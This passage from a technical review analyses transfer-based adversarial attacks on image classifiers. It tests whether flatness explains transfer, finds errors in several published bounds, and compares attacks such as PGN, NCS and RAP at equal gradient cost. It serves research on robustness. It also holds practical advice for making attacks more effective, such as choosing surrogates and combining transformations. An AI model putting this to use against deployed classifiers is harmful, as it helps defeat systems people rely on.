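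GGS has the most convincing result, with gains of about eight points from both surrogates and half as many gradient evaluations. The gain was nearly ten points when Niu and colleagues made adversarial examples on the transformer ViT. Across ten random seeds, GGS's average varied by only 0.2 to 0.7 points, far less than its lead. GGS was also faster, processing 4.9 images per second on a ResNet-50 surrogate compared with 2.5 for PGN.

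The dual-order attack and NHTR also outperform PGN by more than its usual variation between runs, but the dual-order attack uses twice as many gradient evaluations as PGN, and NHTR uses one and a half times as many. PGN's success had nearly levelled off with 12 neighbours in the experiments by Ge and colleagues, so giving it 30 or 40 might not close the gap. Without a test that gives each attack the same number of gradient evaluations, we can't tell how much of either lead comes from the extra computation.

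Other teams' results for NCS conflict. Its average lead of about three points exceeds the variation Qiu and colleagues found over ten runs, but some individual leads do not. From Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, for example, NCS reached 91.2% and PGN 90.6%, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.8 points. Zhang and colleagues ran both attacks on the same six targets with the same main settings. From Inception-v3, they measured 87.0% for PGN, almost the same as before, but only 78.8% for NCS. From ResNet-50, the two attacks were nearly level, at 88.9% and 88.3%.

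Niu and colleagues got different results again. On five undefended targets, NCS beat PGN by almost nine points with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, but trailed it by two with ResNet-50. NCS also averaged 64.5% to GGS's 63.5% with Inception-v3, but was ten points behind GGS with ResNet-50. Repeated runs differ by less than a point, so random sampling can't explain disagreements this large. Differences in code or pretrained models are more likely causes, and an attack that depends on a narrow range of $\gamma$ may be especially sensitive to them.

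## Whether flatness explains transfer

Most attacks that search for flat regions of the loss surface transfer better than the attacks they build on, but this doesn't show that flatness is the reason. The flatness-seeking attacks also average gradients, use more computation and finish at a different loss, and any of these could explain the improvement.

### The claim

Ge and colleagues assume that if two adversarial examples are made from the same image, the one with smaller gradients around it tends to transfer better. A comparison is fair only if both examples come from the same surrogate model and stay within the same perturbation limit.

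The claim that flatter adversarial examples transfer better has a weak form, which describes only a correlation, and a strong form, in which flatness is the cause. Only the strong form explains transfer, and it implies that making an example flatter while changing nothing else about it would make it more likely to transfer.

Flatness in the input means that the loss changes little when the image changes and the surrogate stays fixed. Flatness in the weights means that it changes little when the surrogate's weights change and the images stay fixed. PGN and similar attacks affect only flatness in the input, but an attacker who trains the surrogate can also affect flatness in the weights. *Going Further* (2023), for example, connects transfer with flatness and with stopping the surrogate's training early.

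Flatness-seeking attacks draw on an analogy with training, where flatness concerns the weights, but even in training the link between flatness and generalisation is disputed. *Transferability Bound Theory*, a 2024 conference paper by Fan, Li and colleagues, cites two earlier results. Dinh and colleagues showed that a network can have a sharp loss surface and still do well on test data. Andriushchenko and colleagues found no strong correlation between flatness and generalisation, particularly in large networks.

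Flatness is hard to compare across networks partly because weights have no natural scale. In a network of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged), doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's can leave every output the same, yet it changes how sharp the minimum looks. Input gradients avoid this problem because pixels have a fixed scale, but they still depend on the scale of the loss. Doubling a classifier's final scores leaves its predicted labels unchanged but roughly doubles the input gradient of a strongly misclassified image. Gradient norms measured on different surrogates are therefore not comparable.

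### Measures that can disagree

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness*, the renamed version of the NCS paper, extend the distinction between zeroth-order flatness (of the loss) and first-order flatness (of its gradient) to any order $n$. They also separate worst-case measures, which take the largest change within a radius $\xi$ of the example, from average-case measures, which take the mean change:

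$$\hat R^{(n)}(x') = \max_{z} \|\nabla^n J(z) - \nabla^n J(x')\|_2, \qquad \bar R^{(n)}(x') = \mathbb{E}_{z}\, \|\nabla^n J(z) - \nabla^n J(x')\|_2 .$$

PGN penalises the size of the gradient, whereas the first-order measure is how much the gradient changes. The measure is therefore zero on a constant slope, however steep the slope is.

Different measures of flatness can rank the same two regions of a loss surface in opposite orders. Within 0.4 of $x = 0$, the largest gradient is 3 on a steady slope, $3x$, and 5 on a fine ripple, $0.1\sin(50x)$, so the slope is flatter by Ge and colleagues' measure. But the standard deviation of the loss is about 0.69 on the slope and 0.07 on the ripple, so the ripple is much flatter by that measure. If the target's loss surface is a shifted copy of the surrogate's, the standard deviation is the better guide here, because the ripple can never change the loss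 by more than 0.2.

### Evidence from loss plots and attack rankings

An early argument that flatness explains transfer came with LGV, a 2022 attack. LGV continues training the surrogate at a high, constant learning rate, collects weights along the way, and uses them to make adversarial examples. The paper proposed a surrogate-target misalignment hypothesis, which holds that the two models' loss surfaces don't line up exactly and that an example in a flat region tolerates the mismatch better.

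The LGV paper supported the flatness explanation by plotting the loss on planes through three points: the original image, an example made with LGV and an example made on the original surrogate alone. The LGV example lay in a flatter region. However, a plane is a two-dimensional slice of a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions. LGV also attacks many versions of the network, which could both improve transfer and produce flatter examples without one causing the other.

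Qiu and colleagues put numbers on the relationship. They made adversarial examples from 100 images with nine attacks, sampled 100 points around each example, and computed two measures. The loss slope is the average change in loss between the example and a sampled point, divided by the distance between them. The other measure is the standard deviation of the loss over the sampled points. These are the results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, in order of transfer (PI-FGSM is another variant of the momentum attack):

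| Attack | Loss slope | Standard deviation | Average success rate on targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 0.440 | 0.4084 | 58.3 |
| NI-FGSM | 0.400 | 0.4077 | 62.8 |
| PI-FGSM | 0.335 | 0.4035 | 68.6 |
| EMI-FGSM | 0.369 | 0.3946 | 79.1 |
| VMI-FGSM | 0.349 | 0.4024 | 79.3 |
| RAP | 0.065 | 0.3939 | 79.6 |
| VNI-FGSM | 0.318 | 0.3968 | 83.9 |
| PGN | 0.100 | 0.3940 | 89.4 |
| NCS | 0.063 | 0.3937 | 94.0 |

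Qiu and colleagues summarised the results with Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 when one ranking is the exact reverse of the other. On Inception-v3, they report a correlation with transfer of −1 for the standard deviation and −0.87 for the slope. On ResNet-50, they report −0.92 and −0.90, respectively.

The slope figures match their table, but the table gives −0.95 and −0.88 for the standard deviation. The value on Inception-v3 cannot be −1, because PI-FGSM has a lower standard deviation there than VMI-FGSM but transfers less well.

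These correlations are still strong, but they come from only nine attacks per surrogate, and the attacks are not independent. Several extend others on the list, and RAP, PGN and NCS all search for flat regions. Any property that the newer attacks share would produce a similar ranking. For example, the number of gradient evaluations at the attacks' usual settings has a rank correlation with transfer of about 0.75 on ResNet-50 and 0.71 on Inception-v3.

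The differences in standard deviation are also very small. A standard deviation estimated from 100 points is typically off by about 7%, and averaging over 100 images reduces this to about 0.7%, or 0.003 on ResNet-50. The values for EMI-FGSM, RAP, PGN and NCS are all within 0.001 of one another, although their success rates range from 79% to 94%. Unless every attack was measured with the same random noise, their order could be due to chance.

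RAP is the clearest exception to the pattern. Its loss slope on ResNet-50 is less than a fifth of EMI-FGSM's, yet it transfers only half a point better. Its slope is also lower than PGN's on both surrogates, but it transfers about ten points worse. A much flatter loss can therefore come with almost no improvement in transfer, or even with worse transfer.

Qiu and colleagues point out that every example in the comparison fooled its surrogate. The examples can still differ in strength, because the surrogate's loss can vary widely among successful examples. The gradient's length also changes with the loss. In the earlier two-class linear classifier, it grows from $0.63\|w\|$ to $0.99\|w\|$ as the loss rises from 1 to 5. A fair test of flatness therefore has to compare examples with the same loss.

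### A bound with flatness and model discrepancy

In *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) try to explain why flatness would help, which correlations can't show. They prove an upper bound on how badly an adversarial example can do against unseen models.

They treat the surrogates as a random sample of $K$ models from one distribution, $S$, and the target as a random model from another, $T$. Their loss measures the attack's failure, so the attacker minimises it and looks for flat minima instead of flat maxima. Let $R_T(x')$ be the expected failure of example $x'$ on a random target, and $\hat R_S(x')$ its average failure on the attacker's surrogates. With high probability over the choice of surrogates,

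$$R_T(x') \le \hat R_S(x') + \left[\max_{\|e\|_2 \le \rho} \hat R_S(x' + e) - \hat R_S(x')\right] + \frac{1}{c_1} D + c_2 r + \varepsilon_K .$$

The five terms on the right are:

- the failure on the surrogates themselves, which is close to zero for most iterative attacks;
- the sharpness, or how much that failure can increase when the example shifts by up to $\rho$;
- the discrepancy $D$ between the target and surrogate distributions, which considers only perturbed images whose expected failure on $S$ is at most $r$;
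- a constant proportional to that cutoff, $r$;
- an allowance, $\varepsilon_K$, for having only $K$ surrogates.

Flatness has a narrow role in the proof. The first two terms and the last term of the bound limit an example's failure on other models from $S$, the distribution that supplied the surrogates. The step from $S$ to $T$ depends on $D$ and the constant. Flatness therefore helps an example transfer to models that resemble the surrogates, but the bound gives no reason to expect flatness to compensate when the target is unlike them.

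In the simplest version of the bound, the loss lies between 0 and 1 and $D$ is based on total variation (a standard distance between probability distributions), so $c_1$ can be 1. $D$ is then the largest difference between expected failure on targets and on surrogates, over all the images that meet the cutoff. The difference for any one of those images can't exceed the largest difference, so this part of the theorem is true by definition.

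Suppose an example has a surrogate failure of 0.02 and a sharpness of 0.10. Ignoring $\varepsilon_K$, a discrepancy of 0.05 limits the failure on targets to 0.17. A discrepancy of 0.90 raises the limit to 1.02, which guarantees nothing, since failure can't exceed 1. Removing all the sharpness would lower that limit only to 0.92.

In practice $D$ is unknown, so the attacker can't calculate the bound. $D$ is the same for every example that meets the cutoff, so among those with equal surrogate failure, the flatter one has the smaller upper bound on failure. But it may still fail more often. For instance, an example with a bound of 0.17 could fail 15% of the time, while one with a bound of 0.30 fails only 5% of the time.

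Other versions give $D$ less weight but have a larger constant. In the version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $c_1 = 2$ halves the weight on $D$ but requires $c_2$ to be at least about 2.2. This trade-off is worthwhile when the examples rarely fail on the surrogates, because $r$ can then be small. It still leaves a term that the attacker can't calculate.

The bound also does not apply to attacks from a single surrogate, the setting of most transfer experiments, because the formula for the allowance $\varepsilon_K$ divides by $2(K-1)$ inside a square root. Adding surrogates reduces $\varepsilon_K$ slowly because the number of pixels appears in the numerator. If the radius $\rho$ equals the perturbation limit in the formula, reducing $\varepsilon_K$ to 1 for a 299 by 299 colour image would take more than 46,000 surrogates.

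Zheng and colleagues accept that sharpness alone can't guarantee transfer and that an attacker can't minimise $D$ directly. They use the theory as a guide and choose surrogates with different weaknesses. These are convolutional and transformer-like networks, with normally and adversarially trained versions of each. They criticise RAP, PGN and NCS for optimising flatness on the surrogate without accounting for how the surrogate differs from the target.

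### A bound that separates slope from curvature

Fan and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that flatter examples need not transfer better. Their theorem limits the difference between the target's loss and the surrogate's, $\Delta(z) = J_{\text{target}}(z) - J(z)$. If $\eta$ is the perturbation and $x' = x + \eta$, then for small $\eta$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta(x')^2] \le \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(x)^2 + C\|\eta\|^2\|\nabla\Delta(x)\|^2\right] + (1+C)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|\eta\|^2\|\nabla J(x')\|^2\right] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\eta\|^2 \sum_i |H_{ii}(x')|\Big],$$

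where the averages are over images and $C$ is between 0 and 1.

The first part compares the two models on the clean image, so the perturbation doesn't affect it. The second is the squared gradient norm at the adversarial example, which is what Fan and colleagues mean by flatness. The third is the sum of the absolute values of the second derivatives. It resembles the Hessian trace in NHTR, except that upward and downward curvature can't cancel.

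The theorem rests on five assumptions:

1. The probability density of natural images has an upper limit.
2. The gradient of that density also has an upper limit.
3. An adversarial example is no more probable in nature than the image it came from.
4. The adversarial example's loss is at least as high on the surrogate as on the target.
5. The surrogate has a ResNet-like structure of linear layers followed by ReLU units.

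Fan and colleagues derive the second assumption from the first, but a bounded density can still change abruptly. The fourth assumption usually holds on average, though a weak target may have a higher loss than the surrogate on some images.

One argument against flatness as an explanation for transfer is that an adversarial example can have a small gradient but a large curvature. For instance, $\sin(x^2)$ has peaks at about $x = 1.25$ and $x = 2.80$. Both have a height of 1 and a gradient of zero, but their second derivatives are −6.3 and −31.4.

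This is the contrast between a broad peak and a narrow one, and the bound favours the broad one. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to define flatness. The theorem is evidence against flatness defined as a small gradient at a single point, but not against flatness defined as small gradients throughout a neighbourhood, since such a neighbourhood can't contain a narrow peak wider than the measurement spacing.

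The attack that Fan and colleagues build on the theorem, TPA, in fact looks for flat neighbourhoods. It maximises

$$J(x', y) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{r}\, \|\nabla J(x' + r, y)\|_2 ,$$

with each pixel of $r$ drawn from ±16. They contrast TPA with attacks that penalise the gradient only at the example itself and count PGN among them, although PGN also samples neighbours. The real difference is that TPA keeps the loss at the image, while PGN averages the loss over the neighbours too.

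TPA is a useful test of the penalty because it doesn't average the loss. Using 10,000 ImageNet images and 20 steps with ResNet-50 as the source model, Fan and colleagues report an average success rate of 97.8% for TPA on 13 other undefended models, compared with 89.1% for RAP and 73.1% for MI-FGSM. Loss averaging, the main source of PGN's improvement, therefore can't explain TPA's lead.

However, the test does not isolate the effect of flatness. TPA estimates the penalty from the difference between two gradients at each neighbour, and its settings multiply the average difference by 100 before adding it to the gradient at the image. The neighbours therefore largely determine the direction, even if the penalty estimate is poor. The main comparison also omits PGN and GNP, and it reports success rates without measuring the gradients or curvature of the finished examples.

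The bound has two weaknesses. First, it depends on the target's loss and gradient at the clean image but not near the adversarial example, which is reasonable only for very small perturbations. At the usual budget of 16/255, a perturbation of a 299 by 299 image can have a Euclidean length of 32, and over that distance the target can behave in ways that its clean-image gradient doesn't predict. Second, at that length the bound multiplies the gradient and curvature terms by about 1,000.

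The final step also contains an error. Fan and colleagues call the right-hand side $K$ and conclude that the target's squared loss is at least the absolute difference between the surrogate's squared loss and $K$. Suppose the surrogate's loss is 1 and the target's is 0.5, so the square of their difference is 0.25. With $K = 0.25$, the target's squared loss should be at least 0.75, but it is only 0.25. A correct bound compares the losses before squaring, which gives a target loss of at least $1 - \sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$. The qualitative point still holds, because a smaller $K$ still raises the guaranteed loss on the target.

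### A reply based on average flatness

In the later version of their paper, Qiu and colleagues object that this analysis covers only first-order flatness and so wrongly concludes that flatness hardly matters. The objection is mistaken, because the bound has a second-order term and the stated conclusion is that flatness isn't enough for transfer.

They also give their own bound on the difference between the target's loss and the surrogate's. The bound is a sum over all orders $n$. Each term contains the surrogate's average-case flatness, the target's, and the average difference between the two models' derivatives, all multiplied by $\|\eta\|^n / n!$. They call improving the surrogate's flatness "both necessary and sufficient" in practice, since it is the only one of these quantities the attacker can influence.

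The theorem doesn't support the claim that flatness explains transfer. All its flatness terms describe the neighbourhood of the original image, because the proof expands the loss around that image. These terms are the same for every perturbation of the image, so the bound gives no reason to expect a flat adversarial example to transfer better than a sharp one from the same image.

Qiu and colleagues argue that the higher-order terms shrink quickly because the perturbation is much smaller than 1. Each pixel does change by at most 0.063, but the proof multiplies Euclidean lengths. For a perturbation of length 32, the factor $\|\eta\|^n / n!$ grows until about the 32nd term.

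A simpler inequality gives flatness the role they intend. For points $z$ near the adversarial example, the triangle inequality gives

$$|J_{\text{target}}(x') - J(x')| \le \mathbb{E}|J(z) - J(x')| + \mathbb{E}|J_{\text{target}}(z) - J_{\text{target}}(x')| + \mathbb{E}|J_{\text{target}}(z) - J(z)| .$$

The first term is the surrogate's flatness at the adversarial example, which the attacker can improve. The other two are the target's flatness and the average disagreement between the two models near that example. If the surrogate's loss is 10 throughout the neighbourhood and the target's is 1, both surfaces are flat and the attack still fails. All three bounds have this problem, because the surrogate's flatness doesn't determine how high the target's loss is.

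### Other explanations

Averaging may work because it aligns the surrogate's gradient with the target's. Wu and colleagues measured this alignment for vr-IGSM and found that smoothed gradients matched the target's better. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2025) describes a related theory by Yang and colleagues, who in 2021 derived a lower bound on transfer from the smoothness of the models and the similarity of their gradients. Smoothness here is a property of the whole network. Attackers have applied the theory by fine-tuning surrogates to make them smoother, which can improve every step of an attack as well as its endpoint.

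Better alignment doesn't require flatness. In the earlier example of a rising trend with a ripple, averaging helps the attack follow the trend, so it transfers well to a target that has only the trend. But the region where the attack ends is no flatter than any other, because the surrogate's loss has the same ripple everywhere.

A second possibility is that averaging suppresses features specific to one network. Transfer improved when He and colleagues gave less weight to the network-specific part of a perturbation, without searching for flat regions of the loss surface.

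Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image may work in a similar way. Adding fixed noise to an image has the same effect as changing the biases in a network's first layer, so the average resembles an attack on many slightly different surrogates. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* analyses ordinary ensembles in terms of how vulnerable, diverse and complex the surrogates are, and recommends using more surrogates with greater variety.

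These mechanisms can also produce flatness as a by-product. An adversarial example that many slightly different surrogates strongly misclassify will tend to keep a high loss when the image changes slightly, whether its transfer to the target depends on that flatness or on its ability to fool many models.

The ablation of PGN fits both kinds of explanation, because averaging with almost no penalty gave about six sevenths of PGN's improvement, and averaging aligns gradients as well as favouring broad peaks. The smaller improvement from the penalty supports flatness more specifically, as does TPA's success. However, GGS transfers well by sampling uphill, and RAP transfers worse than PGN even though it finds flatter regions. Flatness probably contributes, but these results make it unlikely to be the main reason that neighbourhood attacks transfer.

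### An experiment to separate them

A direct test would hold the surrogate's loss fixed and vary only the flatness. For each image, a researcher could run an ordinary attack until the surrogate's loss reached a chosen value, such as 8. The researcher would then adjust one copy of the attacked image to lower the average gradient norm in its neighbourhood and another copy to raise it, keeping the loss at 8 and the perturbation at the same length in both.

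If flatness causes transfer, the flatter of the two copies should fool unseen models more often. If flatness is a by-product, both copies should do about equally well, as long as the moves don't also change how much of the perturbation exploits features the models share. The researcher could check this with He and colleagues' method, using a separate set of models to estimate the shared direction and matching the two copies on how far they extend along it.

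A second test would separate the effect of the path an attack takes from the effect of where it ends. One attack would average gradients for most of its steps and then follow the raw gradient to a narrow peak. Another would start with raw gradients and finish by seeking a flat region. The first should keep most of its advantage if alignment during the attack explains transfer, but lose it if flatness does. Final loss and perturbation length would again have to match.

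Neither the comparison of nine attacks nor the main experiments on PGN and TPA hold the surrogate's loss fixed in this way. The nine-attack data could provide a rough version of the first test. Nine examples per image make 36 pairs, or 3,600 over 100 images. Among pairs with nearly equal surrogate loss, one could count how often the flatter example fools a target that the sharper one doesn't. The pairs share examples, so they aren't independent, but they would test the claim on individual examples, which nine averages can't do.

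## Comparisons at equal cost on undefended classifiers

An attack that averages 20 gradients per step uses about 20 times as much computation as one that uses a single gradient, so some of its success may come from the extra computation. To find out how much, researchers have to give the simpler attack the same number of gradient evaluations, or at least count the evaluations each attack uses.

### Counting gradient evaluations

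With ten steps, MI-FGSM computes 10 gradients per image, GNP 20, NCS and GGS 200, VMI-FGSM and GRA 210, and PGN 400.

RAP computes far more gradients, 3,100 by Qiu and colleagues' count, or 3,400 including the one after each search for a low loss.

These counts predict running time well. When Ge and colleagues timed I-FGSM, each gradient took about 5 milliseconds, with or without the finite-difference penalty. At that rate, PGN would take about 33 minutes for 1,000 images, and RAP would take more than four hours.

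The time needed to attack a single image also depends on which gradients the attacker can compute in parallel. VMI-FGSM's neighbours don't depend on one another, so a processor with enough memory can handle a whole step as one batch. PGN needs two batches per step, because each second gradient is computed at a point that depends on the first. GGS has to compute its 20 gradients one after another, and RAP's inner search is also sequential.

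### What a baseline gains from more gradients

Running MI-FGSM for more steps is the simplest way to use more computation, but it doesn't improve transfer. In *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran three momentum attacks for up to 100 steps. (This is not the team of Zhao and colleagues who penalised gradient norms in training.) All three attacks converged within ten steps, and further steps did not improve transfer and sometimes reduced it. MI-FGSM with 400 steps would therefore probably be no stronger a baseline for PGN than MI-FGSM with ten.

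*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents TA-Bench, a benchmark of more than 30 attacks, and compares variance tuning with a baseline that computes the same number of gradients per step. The baseline computes them on copies of the image with uniform noise added, then averages them without any correction. Averaged over ten surrogates, the baseline transferred slightly better. The same happened with two other attacks that average gradients over altered copies.

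Li and colleagues conclude that the averaging may matter more than the mechanisms the attacks' designers proposed. This agrees with the earlier algebra for variance tuning, in which the correction mostly cancels the current gradient and leaves the neighbour average.

An attacker can also compute the extra gradients on resized copies. In an extended version of their study, *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2023), Zhao and colleagues compared variance tuning with DIM, the attack that randomly resizes and pads the image. They treated variance tuning as a form of input augmentation that adds noise. These are the success rates from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50:

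| Attack | Copies per step | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DIM | 1 | 65.4 |
| Variance tuning | 20 | 68.6 |
| DIM | 20 | 76.5 |

Variance tuning is almost eight points worse than DIM when both use the same amount of compute. It looks better when it uses 20 noisy copies and DIM uses one. Repeated runs of such attacks varied by at most 1.3 points, so randomness doesn't explain the reversal.

Zhao and colleagues attribute DIM's advantage to more varied inputs, but this explanation is less well supported than the success rates. They measured variety by how much each transformation changes the surrogate's score for its top label, and found 0.23 for DIM and 0.00009 for noise. The measure is questionable because it can be negative, as it was for Admix, so increases and decreases can cancel. Noise that raised the score on half the copies and lowered it on the other half would register as almost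 no variety.

Random input changes can help even without extra gradients. Li and colleagues searched for the best combination of input changes and momentum, allowing one altered copy per step. The best combination added uniform noise, dropped random patches of the perturbation, resized and padded the image, shifted it, and looked ahead along the previous gradient. Its average success rate over all pairs of ten models was 57.6%, compared with 8.4% for I-FGSM. Both attacks used 100 gradients and a budget of 8/255. Because momentum accumulates gradients from different random copies, the attack gets some of the benefit of averaging without computing several gradients per step.

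### Equal budgets, unequal perturbations

Two attacks with the same perturbation budget can change an image by different amounts. Zhao and colleagues measured image quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which can be converted into a typical change per pixel value. The next table gives success rates for attacks crafted on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255, averaged over three convolutional networks and one transformer.

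| Attack | Average success rate | Typical change per pixel value (0 to 255 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative attack | 54.3 | 10.0 |
| MI-FGSM | 62.8 | 14.6 |
| Variance tuning without momentum | 72.7 | 11.0 |
| DIM without momentum | 76.2 | 10.2 |

Momentum makes the perturbation almost 50% larger, which supports Dong and colleagues' suspicion that some of its benefit comes from size alone. Sampling neighbours improves transfer more and barely enlarges the perturbation, so size can't explain most of the gain. Sampling does take far more computation here, with five copies per step for 50 steps compared with MI-FGSM's ten gradients.

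### The 2026 benchmark

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues is the broadest recent comparison and includes most of the attacks discussed so far. It uses ResNet-50 as the surrogate model and seven undefended models as targets: the convolutional networks VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, and the transformers ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin.

Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much computation their attacks use, but their own tables list only success rates. The following table adds the number of gradients each attack uses at its designers' settings. NCS appears in the benchmark under its later name, MEF.

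| Attack | Gradients per image | Three convolutional networks | Four vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 49.6 | 22.8 |
| DIM | 10 | 64.8 | 40.5 |
| GNP | 20 | 59.5 | 30.1 |
| NCS | 200 | 93.6 | 81.6 |
| VMI-FGSM | 210 | 65.0 | 46.7 |
| GRA | 210 | 83.3 | 63.0 |
| PGN | 400 | 86.8 | 67.3 |
| RAP | 3,100 or more | 78.9 | 43.1 |

NCS, VMI-FGSM and GRA require almost the same amount of computation, yet their success rates span 29 points on convolutional networks and 35 on transformers. Computation alone therefore can't explain the differences between neighbourhood attacks. Where an attack takes its gradients and how it combines them also matter a great deal.

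PGN needs twice as many gradients as NCS and succeeds less often on each of the seven targets. It beats GRA by only about four points while using almost twice the computation.

DIM matches VMI-FGSM on convolutional networks with a twenty-first of the gradients, although it falls six points behind on transformers. It also beats GNP on both kinds of target with half the gradients. An attacker limited to 10 or 20 gradients should therefore try resizing the image before trying a gradient-norm penalty.

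RAP's position is harder to interpret. It usually runs for 400 steps, while Wang and colleagues give ten as the general setting for untargeted attacks and leave the details of each attack to their code. If they ran fewer than 400 steps, the benchmark understates what RAP can do, but if they ran all 400, RAP is a very inefficient use of computation.

The table omits an important comparison, MI-FGSM with plain averaging over 20 neighbours at a radius of about 3ε. Li and colleagues recommend this kind of control for any attack that samples altered images. The short-step version of PGN is close to this control, and its results suggest that plain wide averaging could plausibly match GRA in the benchmark, but probably not NCS.

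### How far to trust the ranking

Some of the researchers who built the benchmark also designed attacks that it ranks, including VMI-FGSM, EMI-FGSM, PGN and Admix. Researchers tend to know the best settings for their own methods, so this overlap could favour those attacks. It can't explain why NCS, which came from a different team, ranked first, beating PGN by 6.8 points on convolutional networks and 14.3 on transformers.

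This strongly supports NCS, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Niu and colleagues found such a lead from ResNet-50. Sampling error can't explain the disagreement, because a success rate near 50% on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and NCS leads PGN in the benchmark by at least 5.9 points on every undefended target.

MI-FGSM is a fairer baseline than VMI-FGSM for AdaMSI-FGM, which changes the momentum and step size and, as Wang and colleagues describe it, needs no additional gradients. On convolutional targets, AdaMSI-FGM averages 54.3%, nearly five points above MI-FGSM. Although Wang and colleagues themselves complain of unfair comparisons, they ignore differences in computation when they note that several later attacks, including AdaMSI-FGM, fail to beat VMI-FGSM.

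Baseline results also differ between studies with similar setups. Wang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both ran MI-FGSM from ResNet-50 for ten steps at 16/255. The attack fooled Inception-v3 37.4% of the time and ViT 14.5% of the time in the benchmark, compared with 55.8% and 31.4% in the other study.

Errors made before any attack explain only a little of this. ViT misclassified 5.3% of the original images in Zhao and colleagues' study, while the three convolutional targets classified them all correctly. Differences in pretrained weights are another possible cause. Wang and colleagues point out that newer ResNet weights in a widely used software library come from training with stronger data augmentation and are more robust, so two papers can both report results for "ResNet-50" but use quite different networks.

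These discrepancies are more than twice as large as the gap between the MI-FGSM figures from Wang and He and those from Ge and colleagues. They are also larger than most of the improvements reported for new attacks.

Smaller differences come from how the target preprocesses its input. Many studies feed the adversarial image straight into the target, but deployed classifiers usually resize and crop it first. When Li and colleagues restored each target's standard preprocessing, the average success rate of I-FGSM examples crafted on ResNet-50 fell from 13.8% to 12.2%.

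### Transformer targets

Every attack in the benchmark table transfers less well from ResNet-50 to transformers than to convolutional networks. The drop is 36 points for RAP and 27 for MI-FGSM, but only 18 to 20 for VMI-FGSM, GRA and PGN, and 12 for NCS. The four attacks with the smallest drops all sample random neighbours.

The gap narrows for the strongest attacks because high success rates can't rise much further. This limit doesn't explain why RAP leads VMI-FGSM by 14 points on convolutional networks but trails it by nearly four on transformers. The reversal resembles the one between VMI-FGSM and EMI-FGSM, and the same untested explanation could apply, that random sampling smooths out more of what is specific to convolutional networks.

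Averages over transformers also hide large differences between models. PGN fools Visformer 76.9% of the time and ViT 50.1%. For NCS the rates are 88.7% and 68.4%. ViT is the hardest undefended target for all eight attacks in the table.

How hard a model is to fool may depend partly on how recent it is, as well as on its architecture. Li and colleagues' combined attack, run from ResNet-152 at a budget of 8/255, fooled three older convolutional networks between 90% and 97% of the time, but the newer EfficientNetV2 and ConvNeXt only 68% and 71% of the time. It averaged 54% against four transformers. The three convolutional targets in the 2026 benchmark are all of the older, easier kind, so an average of 87% or 94% there is a poor guide to success against a current convolutional network.

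### The choice of surrogate

TA-Bench also measures how much depends on the surrogate. Li and colleagues used each of ten models to attack the other nine, on 5,000 images that all ten classified correctly. They report the targets' remaining accuracy, which is 100% minus the success rate. The average success rates for five of the surrogates were:

| Surrogate | I-FGSM | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|
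| ViT | 9.7 | 67.3 |
| ConvNeXt | 11.7 | 66.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 12.2 | 64.3 |
| VGG-19 | 8.8 | 51.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 6.3 | 41.4 |

Switching the surrogate from Inception-v3 to ViT raises the combined attack's success by 26 points without computing more gradients. That is more than most new attacks gain over their predecessors. Inception-v3 was the worst of the ten surrogates for the combined attack, although many of the original papers on gradient averaging took most of their results from it. The best surrogate was ResNet-50 for I-FGSM but ViT for the combined attack.

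Li and colleagues conclude that transformers generally make better surrogates than traditional convolutional networks. The advantage over ResNet-50 is smaller than it appears, because each surrogate has a different set of targets. ResNet-50's targets include ViT, which is hard to attack, while ViT's include ResNet-50 instead.

Their results for SGM, an attack that passes more of the gradient through a network's skip connections, allow a correction for this. Over all nine targets, ViT averages 71.2% and ResNet-50 68.0%. Over the eight targets that both surrogates attacked, the averages are 71.4% and 70.1%. ViT is more consistent, with a worst result of 63% compared with 52% for ResNet-50, but ResNet-50 is much better against similar networks. It fools VGG-19 97% of the time, compared with 72% for ViT.

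An attacker can also modify the surrogate once and reuse it. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients better reflect the distribution of the training data, then runs ordinary MI-FGSM. In the benchmark it averaged 96.5% on the three convolutional networks and 82.0% on the four transformers. NCS does about as well on the transformers but uses 200 gradients per image, while DRA uses 10 after the fine-tuning. The comparison favours NCS for an attacker with a few images and no training data, and DRA for one with many images to alter.

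DRA's gain depends heavily on the attack it is used with. In Li and colleagues' tests with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DRA's fine-tuning raised the success rate of I-FGSM from 12.2% to 51.5% but lowered that of the combined attack from 64.3% to 48.9%. A method that greatly improves a weak baseline may not improve a strong one, and most papers on gradient averaging and penalties report their main results against weak baselines.

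### Combining averaging with input transformations

Ge and colleagues' tests of PGN with input transformations show the same overlap. The next table gives average success rates for attacks transferred from Inception-v3 to three undefended convolutional networks. PGN alone averages 87.1%.

| Transformation | Without PGN | With PGN | Change from PGN alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIM: random resizing and padding | 67.4 | 90.9 | +3.8 |
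| TIM: blurred gradient | 48.9 | 82.2 | −4.9 |
| SIM: copies at several brightness levels | 67.5 | 89.2 | +2.1 |
| Admix: small amounts of other images | 75.1 | 90.3 | +3.2 |
| SSA: random changes to the image's frequencies | 84.3 | 87.5 | +0.4 |

Adding PGN to DIM brings 23 points, but adding DIM to PGN brings fewer than four. Papers usually report the first kind of comparison, which makes the methods look more complementary than they are. PGN adds the least to SSA, about three points. SSA already adds random noise and rescales the image's frequencies before computing the gradient, which probably has much of the same effect as sampling neighbours in PGN.

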